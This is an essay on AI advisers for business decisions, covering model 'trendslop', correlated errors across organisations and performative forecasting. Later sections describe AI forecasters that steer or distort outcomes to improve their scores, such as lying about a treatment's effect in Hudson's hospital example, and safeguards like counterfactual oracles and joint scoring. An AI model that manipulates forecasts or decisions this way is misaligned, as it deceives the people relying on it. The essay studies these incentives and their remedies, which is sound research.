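The adviser could also check its forecasts against one another hundreds of times, which human experts rarely have the patience to do. In the example above, the conditional forecasts imply a 22.5% chance of a carmaker's order. If the adviser answers 40% when asked for that probability directly, at least one of its numbers is wrong, or the three scenarios leave out a future in which orders are common.

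Taylor blames some of the Bank's recent errors on starting each forecast from the previous one and adding the latest news, which lets old distortions build up. An AI adviser that revises its previous estimate every month could accumulate errors in the same way. It should occasionally make a new estimate without seeing its earlier numbers, and the company should investigate any large gap between the old and new estimates.

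The Bank's check on coverage is harder to copy because it depends on an outside reference. If the same adviser writes the scenarios and supplies the reference, a close match shows only that the adviser's numbers are consistent. The battery maker would do better to use its sales managers' odds, a second forecasting system, or the record of how past projects turned out.

A central bank also has to consider how its words will affect markets. After the Bank of England's April meeting, investors cut the number of rate rises they expected by the end of the year from 3 to 2.6, according to Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026). The Bank then has to base its next projections on the new market path for rates. A private adviser to one battery company has little effect on markets, so it can give an explicit probability for each scenario and change it the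 following week.

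## How AI advice narrows the options people consider

AI advice can narrow the options a board considers, even when the adviser attaches a careful probability to every scenario. The model tends to return to popular ideas, and readers may stop searching once they have a plausible answer. The narrowing can also spread across an industry if many organisations put similar questions to similar systems.

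### Why models return to the same ideas

A consultant who weighs each client's circumstances should give different companies different advice. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested whether language models do this by asking seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to pick a side in seven business dilemmas. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the test involved 15,000 simulations in total.

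The dilemmas in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* were whether to explore new business or exploit the existing one, centralise or decentralise, plan for the short or the long term, compete or collaborate, change radically or gradually, sell a distinctive product or a cheap standard one, and automate work or use technology to help the people who do it.

The researchers varied the company, from start-ups to conglomerates, and the wording, from open questions to requests for pros and cons. On most of the dilemmas, the models still recommended the same side. They nearly always recommended a distinctive product, help for workers instead of automation, and long-term plans, even where a company's survival might depend on the next few months. The main exception was the choice between new and existing business, where ChatGPT tended to recommend the new and other models the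 existing. Better prompts and more context had only a limited effect.

When the models didn't have to choose, they often recommended pursuing both options. Hybrid strategies are risky because a company that pursues low costs and a premium brand together may achieve neither. The battery maker should be wary of this tendency, since the half plant with room to expand is also a compromise. The payoff table gives good reasons to build it, but a model might recommend it only because it is the middle option. The company could check by lowering the half plant's payoffs until it is clearly the worst choice, then asking the model again.

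The trendslop study had no correct answers to compare the advice with, so it shows that the advice hardly varied, but not how often it was wrong. Forced choices can also distort results. Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that the way earlier researchers presented the options had confounded their findings about models' moral views. This is probably a smaller problem here, because rewording the business questions changed so little.

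HedgeNordic describes a test with a clearer right answer. Models chose between the S&P 500, the best-known index of American shares, and another asset, using a short narrative and each asset's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. When prompted to draw on previous experience, they picked the S&P 500 in a quarter of cases where both the narrative and the ratio favoured the other asset. The bias was generally somewhat stronger in Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, so newer models are not necessarily less biased. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models also repeatedly rank AI first when people ask for recommendations in several fields.

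*Mean Articulation Machines*, an essay in the *Strategy Science* special issue on AI, offers an explanation for this narrowing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). During training, it learns common patterns fastest and weights them most heavily. When the model writes, the software that picks each token usually discards the least likely candidates.

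Suppose, as a simplification, that the model picks from whole ideas. It gives a premium brand a 60% chance, cost-cutting 25% and a partnership 10%, and 50 rarer ideas share the remaining 5%. A common setting keeps only the smallest group of candidates whose chances add up to at least 90%. Here that group is the three popular ideas, so none of the other 50 could appear, however many times the company asked.

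The essay goes further and argues that scientific and strategic breakthroughs are out of reach for language models. The AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 has since disproved this for mathematics. But an AI system working on a proof can make thousands of attempts and check each one, while a company can't quickly check a strategy. Search and checking therefore seem able to overcome the pull towards common answers, but ordinary requests for strategic advice involve little of either.

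*AI与人* (刘, 2026), a feature in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a comparison of 22 models and 102 people on tests of divergent thinking. The models' ideas were individually more original than the people's, but also more alike. A company could therefore reasonably be pleased with an AI's idea even though its competitors have received a similar one.

### What readers do with the answer

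A board can ignore a predictable suggestion if it keeps looking for alternatives, but the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) argues that AI weakens the incentive to keep looking. A coherent account of a problem now takes almost no effort to produce, but is as hard to evaluate as ever. Once a board has one account, asking for another can feel like delay. Directors may then test three options rigorously without asking whether they should be considering different ones.

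Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, describe an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, gives the details. Participants looked at a recent price chart and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult a version of ChatGPT with no live market data, without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone gave a second forecast.

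Participants who had used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average and became less accurate, while those who had talked to one another lowered theirs by $2.20 and became more accurate. The ChatGPT users were also more likely to give their second forecast to a decimal place, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

Everyone forecast the same share, Nvidia, so the accuracy result depends heavily on how it happened to perform, and a stronger month would have made the optimists look more accurate. The shift towards higher and more precise forecasts is better evidence, and it matches how models forecast on their own. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extend recent trends too far, forecast returns that are too high and give ranges that are too narrow. The executives seem to have picked up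 all three tendencies. But the experiment compared AI without discussion to discussion without AI, so it can't show what would have happened if people had used both.

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* reports a different result. In this experiment, 348 people who had been responsible for business strategy in their jobs watched pitch videos for two Kickstarter start-ups. One sold a water-filter bottle and later succeeded, while the other sold a charging and storage device for power sockets and failed. Participants listed the pros and cons of each, then predicted which would do better. Some had a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and some had only three minutes for each start-up.

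| | No time limit, no AI | No time limit, AI | Time limit, no AI | Time limit, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories covered, out of 20 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Points per category | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Chose the successful start-up | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

Each start-up had ten categories, which were topics such as costs, market size and ease of imitation. People with the chatbot covered more categories in less depth. They also gave more attention to matters other than the customer, such as costs, funding and competition. Without a time limit, the share of points about these matters rose from 17% to 42%.

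Part of this apparent broadening came from the study's design, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give pros and cons under the same kinds of headings that they later used to measure breadth. Lists made with AI also differed more from the average list, but longer lists tend to differ more from it on the measure used.

None of the differences in the bottom row was statistically significant. Across both time conditions, 65% of people with AI chose correctly, compared with 58% of those without it. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −3 to +18 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or none. The experiment also used only one pair of start-ups.

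The chatbot's users felt more overloaded and more pressed for time, even when they had no time limit. They also felt less ownership of their lists and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. A director affected in the same way may find it harder to defend their reasoning when a colleague challenges it.

Other studies have found that AI help improves forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident. AI has also improved since the Nvidia experiment. Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested AI on 3,068 estimates of how much a policy or programme changed an outcome, taken from 39 papers. She sees considerable scope for such forecasts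 to inform decisions.

Better forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. In a study of bakeries cited by *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell.

The form of the advice probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. The executives wanted one number from ChatGPT, and their estimates moved toward its usual errors. The people judging start-ups used a chatbot instructed to cover many topics, and they considered more of them. An adviser that starts with a recommendation is more likely to have the effect found in the Nvidia experiment, even if it runs on a much better model.

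### When many organisations get the same advice

AI advice can make each director more accurate but the board as a whole less accurate. Suppose ten directors estimate demand, each with a typical error of 20%. If their errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the average of their estimates has a typical error of about 6%. If the directors all consult the same AI adviser, each one's typical error might fall to 15%, but their errors might have a correlation of 0.6 because they come partly from the same source. The typical error of the average would then rise to 12%.

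*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula behind this. If *N* people or systems each have an error variance of *σ*², and their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error is (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*². Adding more people or systems shrinks only the first term, so the variance stays above *ρσ*² however many there are.

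They estimated this floor by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios and measuring the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value did not explain. The variance of that part was 0.021 for a single model, and no amount of mixing models could reduce it below about 0.010. Pairs of more capable models also behaved more alike, but whether a pair came from the same company made no significant difference. All 21 pairs were drawn from the same seven models, so this evidence is weaker than its small p-values suggest.

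Ross and colleagues then simulated markets in which some of the traders were copies of one model. When the copies had accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the share's true value. Adding more had the opposite effect when they all read commentary falsely claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral. The false commentary told the models to trade on the lower value, so it was closer to an attack than to an honest mistake.

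Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared adviser can do damage even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. Suppose five battery companies have to decide whether the market has room for a new plant. Their own analysts are each right 70% of the time, independently. When there is no room, the chance that at least four of the five build anyway is about 3%. If they all switch to one adviser that is right 80% of the time, each company makes fewer mistakes, but the chance that all five build when there is no room is 20%.

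Banks face a similar problem. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few suppliers of AI models as a possible risk to the whole financial system. A bank cannot see this risk by looking only at its own contracts. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models the same risk among private investors whose savings are managed by AI agents that share market data and risk checks. If many agents sell at once, prices fall, and the lower prices feed into every agent's next risk check.

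Countries that try different policies on reoffending can learn from each other's results. They would also lose this source of knowledge if they all adopted the policy that the same model recommended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that switching suppliers may offer limited protection, because separately developed models can process information in similar ways and share weaknesses.

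AI models give more similar advice on some questions than on others. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier collected 127,918 answers to everyday questions from 65 models. When asked what to study, the models answered computer science 90% of the time. When asked where to put $10,000, they chose an index fund in 98% of the answers that named something. In contrast, *AI Model Groupthink* (Magic Numbers, 2026) scored 12 models on how well each model's "top three" lists matched the consensus of the other 11. The scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

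Real users can see even more variety. The New Zealand Marketing Association (2026) reports a study in which 76 people put the same three commercial questions to ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Microsoft Copilot from their own accounts. When asked about pension funds, each service recommended a different fund most often.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. At that level, averaging the three models' forecasts would reduce the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. Part of the correlation arises because Spiro measured error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If three models each gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors would match perfectly although none had made a mistake.

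Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus. Across 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, he found no clear influence. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and it used forecasts from about two months after the launch, when few people could have come to depend on AI.

Competitors especially benefit from getting different advice, because a strategy is usually worth less once everyone has adopted it. Language models seem poorly suited to providing it. In the experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), they were much better than people at coordinating on the same choice, but much worse at choosing differently. They failed to diverge even though they reasoned correctly about the need to do so.

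### How many options people consider without AI

Organisations often considered few options before they had AI. Paul Nutt, a management researcher at Ohio State University, collected case histories of decisions in companies, public bodies and non-profits. Chip and Dan Heath summarise some of his results in *Decisive* (2013). In a set of 168 decisions, only 29% of the organisations considered more than one alternative. Decisions about whether to accept a single proposal failed 52% of the time in the long run, compared with 32% of those with two or more alternatives.

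These figures don't prove that adding an alternative prevents failure, because an organisation with time to develop two proposals may also have more money, calmer managers or an easier problem. But they set a low standard for AI, since an adviser that offered three conventional options would have widened the choice in most of Nutt's cases.

The comparison also depends on how people use the adviser. AI can write a persuasive business case for a manager's favourite project in minutes, but the board still sees a single proposal. Even predictable suggestions are an improvement if the manager instead asks what else would solve the problem. The trendslop researchers likewise recommend using language models to generate alternatives and find blind spots, but not to make the final choice.

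### Shouldn't good advice remove options?

One objection is that removing options is part of an adviser's job. A board that had to discuss every possible use of its money would never decide anything, and the start-up experiment suggests that longer lists can overload people. Models may also agree because they are right. An index fund is a sensible place for most people to put $10,000, and one person's investment does little to make the fund worse for others.

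This is a good argument for removing an option after comparing it with others. An option is safest to remove when a single alternative does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. If another site for the battery plant costs more and has no advantage, the adviser can drop it without knowing how likely high demand is. None of the three original options can be ruled out this way, so the board should choose among them.

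The argument is much weaker for options that the adviser never considered, since nobody has found a reason to reject them. It is also weaker among competitors, because selling premium cells could be the best advice for any one battery company but poor advice for five at once. An adviser can shorten the list without hiding anything by recommending one option, showing two or three serious alternatives, and giving one line on why it rejected each of the others. Searching for plans that are nearly as good but very different would help fill that list.

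### Getting people to think first

Asking leaders for their own view before they see the adviser's is a simple precaution, but it doesn't stop a confident answer from swaying them. The executives in the Nvidia experiment wrote down their own forecasts first, and consulting ChatGPT still changed their forecasts. The World Economic Forum article recommends a similar precaution, that leaders explore several ways of framing a problem before AI begins to narrow it.

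Writing down forecasts before hearing the advice gives the board a record. Without the executives' first forecasts, nobody could have seen that they later moved by $5.11. The battery maker could ask each director to write down three options and an estimate of demand, separately and before the adviser reports. If an option disappears after the report, the chair can ask which argument led the directors to drop it. Writing separately also keeps the directors' errors independent, which they would not be if everyone relied on the same adviser.

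Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend using AI first and then debating its findings with coworkers. Their experiment had no group that did both, so the recommendation is a reasonable guess based on the results for discussion alone.

Another approach is to withhold the recommendation, as the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in a 2023 paper on what he calls "evaluative AI". He thinks people given a recommendation tend to either accept it too easily or ignore it, without much thought in either case. In evaluative AI, the person chooses which options to examine, and the system gives evidence for and against each one without recommending any. The battery maker's directors could ask about renting capacity and get the strongest case for and against it, even if the adviser would have ranked that option fifth.

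Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of evaluative AI in 2024. People who saw evidence for and against their hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who received recommendations. They were also slightly more likely to reject the AI when it was right. The GPT-4o chatbot in the start-up experiment worked similarly and broadened people's lists without clearly improving their predictions. Evaluative AI therefore looks like a good way to widen the range of options people consider, but its benefits for the final choice are less certain.

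In the trendslop study, asking for pros and cons did little to change which side the models chose, so a model that lists both sides fairly may still favour the fashionable one. The University of Duisburg-Essen summary suggests asking explicitly for a strong case for the unfashionable option, which for the battery maker might be a cheap standard cell. The directors still have to weigh the evidence, but they can use the argument without accepting the model's judgement of it.

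### Getting different answers from the model

Asking a model to be original has limited effect. When Collier told models to avoid the obvious answer, they converged on the same second answer. Giving the model a random number to choose with did change the result. A company could ask for 20 options and pick three at random for closer study, which would at least bring some less common ideas into the discussion.

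Users could also adjust temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more or less likely to appear, but they can no longer do so in the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It was never a strong remedy. spintax.site's *Why AI product descriptions all sound the same* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which higher temperatures were only weakly linked to novelty and more strongly linked to incoherence.

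More specific prompts can help. Researchers at Meta and MIT had a model first identify the type of task and then choose a prompt that encourages variety, such as asking for several ways to solve an algebra problem. The *Science and Technology Daily* feature reports that this made the answers more varied without lowering their quality. The battery maker could similarly ask for one plan that needs no new factory, one that assumes the rival's battery succeeds, and one that a company with half as much money could carry out. These restrictions make the plans differ more reliably than a general request for creativity does.

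Using several models helps if their errors differ. According to the *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* survey, deliberation improves accuracy when the models are different, but not when they are copies of the same model. Giving each participant different evidence also prevents herding.

A less accurate source can be more useful than a more accurate one. Suppose the adviser's price forecasts have a typical error of 10%. Averaging them with those of a second, equally good model whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the adviser's lowers the error only to 9.7%. The company's sales managers might have a typical error of 14%, but if their errors are unrelated to the adviser's, averaging the two sets of forecasts lowers the error to 8.6%.

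The remaining remedy is to tell the adviser something that competitors can't. Collier found that specific details about the user's situation changed the answers, and Vivalt found signs that fuller descriptions of a study help AI to forecast its results. Romasanta and colleagues found that richer context had only a limited effect, but the contexts they varied included broad descriptions such as "start-up" and "conglomerate", which thousands of companies share. Details such as an unsigned offer from a carmaker, the share of cells that a company's production line rejects, or the date its land option expires are much more likely to distinguish its best plan from a competitor's.

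Private information is only a partial remedy. The World Economic Forum article warns that different data can lead to similar conclusions if every company's AI organises it in the same way. The S&P 500 test shows that a model sometimes sticks with the popular choice even when the figures it is given favour another. The battery maker should therefore ask its question twice, with and without its private facts. If both answers recommend the same plan for the same reasons, its competitors can probably get that plan too.

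## Advice that changes the future it describes

When competitors act on the same advice, they change the market that the advice described. A forecast that affects the outcome it predicts is called performative. It is self-fulfilling if it makes that outcome more likely. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money. Other performative forecasts are self-defeating because they make the outcome less likely, as when drivers hear that a road will be empty and so many choose it that it can fill up.

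An adviser that can influence an event can sometimes improve its forecasting score by making the event easier to predict, so its influence creates a problem of honesty as well as accuracy.

### Can a published forecast be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible. He said that any forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and so undermine itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, replied in 1954 by showing that a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction in advance (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

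Let *f*(*p*) be the true chance of an event after people have heard the forecast *p*. The forecast is correct if

*f*(*p*) = *p*

and any value of *p* that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. After a forecast of 0%, the true chance is at least 0%. After a forecast of 100%, it is at most 100%. If the true chance changes without jumps as the forecast rises, the two must be equal somewhere in between. On a graph, a line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to cross the diagonal.

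The argument fails if people's reactions to a forecast change abruptly. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of one type have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for these patients can be correct, because any forecast above 70% gets them the care and lowers their risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves their risk at 90%.

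Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can get around even this by randomising, and can efficiently learn how from data. For these patients, a system could announce exactly 70% five times out of seven and very slightly more than 70% the other two. On average 70% of the patients would die, so the forecasts would look calibrated. But five in seven patients would not get the extra care, and if every patient received it, only 20% would die.

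Perdomo reaches a similar conclusion with an example in which the forecast affects the outcome. The true chance is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast, except that a forecast of 50% makes it 51%. A forecaster who alternates between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but has an expected Brier score (squared error) of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Forecasting 0% or 100% would score 0.01. Calibration is therefore a poor guide to whether a forecast that affects the outcome is useful.

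### Evidence from elections and markets

Simon worried that polls could change elections. Voters might join the side that is ahead, which political scientists call a bandwagon effect, or rally to the side that is behind, an underdog effect. Besco (2016) ran a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans and found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls. The effect was especially strong among partisans who often discussed their vote with others. Because the experiment recorded survey answers, it shows that polls can change stated support, but it doesn't measure how many votes they change.

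Researchers still disagree about whether front-runners usually gain or lose support when voters learn who is ahead. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* suggests that the answer may depend on the country, and on whether voters are reacting to opinion polls or to actual results from districts that voted earlier. An adviser therefore can't assume that a published forecast will shift the outcome in a particular direction.

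The evidence from the economy is harder to interpret. Investors expected fewer rate rises after the Bank of England's April 2026 meeting, but they heard the committee's decision and its scenarios together, so either could have changed their expectations. ChatGPT raised executives' forecasts in the Nvidia experiment, but the researchers didn't measure trades. Both cases show expectations changing, which is only the first step towards changing an outcome.

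Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers what would happen if investors trusted one forecaster above all others. His example is Warren Buffett. If Buffett's company buys shares in another firm at $30, the purchase might raise the price to $33, and other investors will then buy because he did. Levmore thinks they can be right to follow him even at $33, since Buffett probably expects a gain of more than 10% and chose this firm over many others. If the firm's earnings later disappoint, the price will fall.

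Buffett's advice could also appear wrong because investors followed it. Suppose he announces that he is avoiding private equity, the business of investing in companies whose shares do not trade publicly. Some investors withdraw their money, so private equity firms can afford fewer companies and buy only the most promising ones. If a firm has ten candidates with expected returns of 15%, 14% and so on down to 6%, buying all ten would return 10.5% on average. Buying only the best five would return 13%, so returns would rise after Buffett's warning.

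Levmore calls these claims theoretical and suggestive, because too many other things affect private equity returns and investors can't easily measure the risks. He also expects self-defeating forecasts to become rarer in markets where the same situation recurs, as investors learn to anticipate the second step, but a company that asks about one new factory has no repeated experience to learn from.

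### Why an honest forecast can score worst

Suppose an industry body asks an AI adviser how likely carmakers are to adopt a new battery standard by 2030, and publishes the answer. Carmakers want to choose the standard that everyone else will use, so a higher forecast makes adoption more likely. If publishing a forecast of *p* makes the true chance *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, the forecast is correct only if *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5.

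For an ordinary event, honesty gives the best expected Brier score, because the forecaster can't change how predictable the event is. For a performative forecast, the expected score is

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*))

and the forecaster influences both parts.

| Announced chance | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
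| 25% | 35% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only honest forecast, 50%, gets the worst score. An adviser that announces 100% raises the true chance to 80%. Its forecast is 20 percentage points too high, but it scores better because an event with an 80% chance is easier to predict than a coin toss. Announcing 0% scores equally well, so the adviser gains from pushing the outcome in either direction, even if it has no view about whether the standard should succeed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, which means predicting the present world better, and steering, which means changing the world so that it is easier to predict.

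The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who announces 100% for something that then doesn't happen. With the same *f*(*p*), the best-scoring forecasts are about 84% and 16%, although the true chances are then about 70% and 30%, respectively.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one forecast is honest and a different one scores better. If people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast and follow no special pattern, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point (a forecast that matches the probability it produces), unless it is 0% or 100%.

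They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, using the equivalent of the Brier score. On average, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, roughly the error from overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. These were toy cases, and the error in real ones would depend on how strongly people react.

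For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules under which the best-scoring answer is as close to honest as one likes. But these rules must penalise an error at one probability exponentially more than the same error at another, so a system trained on them might be much less accurate near 50% than near 67%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee answers arbitrarily close to the truth.

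A model trained only on past questions gets no direct reward for steering outcomes, because its answers could not have affected what happened. Hudson describes several ways the incentive could still arise. The model might search for the answer with the highest expected score, or competition might favour systems with the best records on live questions. A company that renews its contract with the most accurate adviser each year creates some of this competitive pressure without intending to.

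### When several forecasts would be correct

Now suppose carmakers react strongly to changes in the forecast near 50% but ignore changes elsewhere. The true chance is 20% if the announced chance is below 40% and 80% if it is above 60%. Between those points it rises in a straight line, so *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 3(*p* − 0.4). There are three fixed points, at 20%, 50% and 80%. The adviser could announce any of them and be right, so the choice of forecast also determines the standard's prospects.

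The forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% have expected Brier scores of 0.16, 0.25 and 0.16, where lower is better. An adviser that wants the best score will avoid 50%, but accuracy gives it no reason to prefer 20% to 80%. In this case the best-scoring forecasts are honest, because small changes in the forecast near 20% or 80% have no effect on carmakers.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast, and the fixed points, the forecasts that would be accurate once published, are 10%, 60% and 90%. The newspaper would be correct if it published either 10% or 90%, but the bank would probably survive if it published 10% and probably fail if it published 90%.

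A forecaster can reach an honest answer by announcing a forecast, observing the true chance that results, and announcing that next. At each step the forecaster treats the latest reaction as fixed, and so gains nothing by trying to steer the outcome. In the first battery example, a forecast of 90% leads to 74%, then 64%, then 59%, and eventually to 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions under which repeatedly retraining a model on new data settles in the same way.

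With three fixed points, the result depends on where the process starts. Forecasts that start at 51% go to 53%, 59%, 77% and then 80%, while those that start at 49% go to 47%, 41%, 23% and then 20%. Two honest advisers whose first estimates differ by two percentage points would end up 60 points apart. An adviser also can't make repeated announcements about a one-off decision, so it would have to simulate them, which requires a good model of how people react.

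### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a way to remove an AI system's reward for steering events through its forecasts. Their counterfactual oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, its answer is hidden from everyone, and an automated program scores that answer once the outcome is known. The system gets no reward for answers that people see, so its best strategy is always to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

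One experiment tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. After a public forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast got a public forecast of 6 and then earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Only a public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct for this company, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. During training, the system's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not.

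The system did what its designers wanted, but its answer described what would happen if nobody read it, and that assumption became false once a board had read it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes this objection to counterfactual questions in general.

For a warning, though, the board may want the counterfactual. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If the battery maker asks how likely a fire is at its warehouse, the useful number is the chance if the company changes nothing, since it hopes to use the answer to make a fire less likely.

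Hiding answers also slows training. If the system hides 2% of its answers, a developer needs about 5,000 questions to get 100 scored ones, and a question about 2035 can't be scored until then. Hiding an answer works only if people can't get much the same answer another way. Rubi and Johannes argue in an Alignment Forum post that people who really want an answer will probably reword the question and ask again, and that the original forecast is then scored in a world that a very similar forecast has influenced.

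A second system causes the same problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but expects people to read the other's. If each keeps adjusting to the other, they can settle only at a fixed point, which the design was supposed to avoid. Companies that consult several advisers on the same question would have this problem from the start.

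### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another approach is to ask for a conditional forecast for each action the organisation might take. If forecasts affect the outcome only through the organisation's choice of action, these conditional forecasts are no longer performative. But the adviser can still influence that choice.

In Hudson's hospital, an honest adviser would predict a 90% chance of death without extra care and 20% with it. The doctors would provide the care, and the adviser's expected Brier score would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the adviser instead claimed that the chance of death was even higher with the care, the doctors would withhold it. The adviser's 90% forecast would then be correct, with an expected score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lying about the extra care improves the adviser's score because death without it is more predictable than survival with it.

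Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and grade each on how much more accurate it is than the others, so that one's gain is the others' loss. If both claim that the care raises the chance of death to 95%, they tie at zero. But either could switch to the honest forecast of 20%. If the doctors act on the most favourable forecast for each option, they will then provide the care, and the honest forecaster's expected squared error will be 0.16, against about 0.72 for its rival. A forecaster no longer gains by making the outcome more predictable, because its rival benefits equally.

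Hudson proves that when competing forecasters all know the true probabilities, the decision-maker ends up with the option it prefers and gets honest forecasts for that option. In toy experiments, training systems on this kind of competition made them more accurate and removed manipulative behaviour they had already learned. The competition gives forecasters less incentive to be honest about the options that the decision-maker rejects.

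The assumption of shared knowledge is hard to satisfy for a battery plant. Two copies of the same model could also make the same mistake about the rejected option, and competition between them would not expose it. Several models from different companies would be better, though the errors of leading models are often strongly correlated.

Joint scoring is also designed for a decision-maker who controls the action, and it can fail if the public reacts to the forecasts directly. In the example with three fixed points, suppose carmakers act on the average of two published forecasts. If one adviser says 20%, the other can say 100%, which brings the average to 60% and the true chance to 80%. The adviser that said 100% is then off by 20 points and its rival by 60, so it wins by influencing the outcome. Conditional forecasts and joint scoring work much better for a board's private choice between plants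 than for a published industry outlook.

### Reporting a range fixed by a rule

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people ask for them in order to be influenced. He worries that an AI system free to choose among several correct answers could learn to use that freedom for its own ends. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove correct if announced. By picking one, the system would make a decision about her company that she never asked it to make.

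Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities that a fixed rule determines in advance. The set should contain exactly the true probabilities that could result if readers acted on the whole set or any part of it. If several sets meet this condition, the system reports the smallest. He proves that a smallest set always exists and is never empty. If the forecast has no effect on the event, the set contains only one probability.

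In simple cases, the answer is a range from the baseline, the chance if the system gives no information, to a self-fulfilling value. The system finds that value by starting at the baseline and repeatedly announcing, observing and announcing again. This holds if a higher forecast never lowers the true chance, the true chance has no jumps, and people who hear a range never react more extremely than they would to some single number within it.

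Suppose the new battery standard has a 45% chance if the adviser says nothing. In the example with three fixed points, the process goes from 45% to 35% and then to 20%, so the adviser would report 20–45%. With a baseline of 55%, it would report 55–80%. The adviser no longer has a choice, but a small error in the baseline can move the whole range to the other side of 50%. The baseline is hard to estimate if carmakers are already reading other forecasts.

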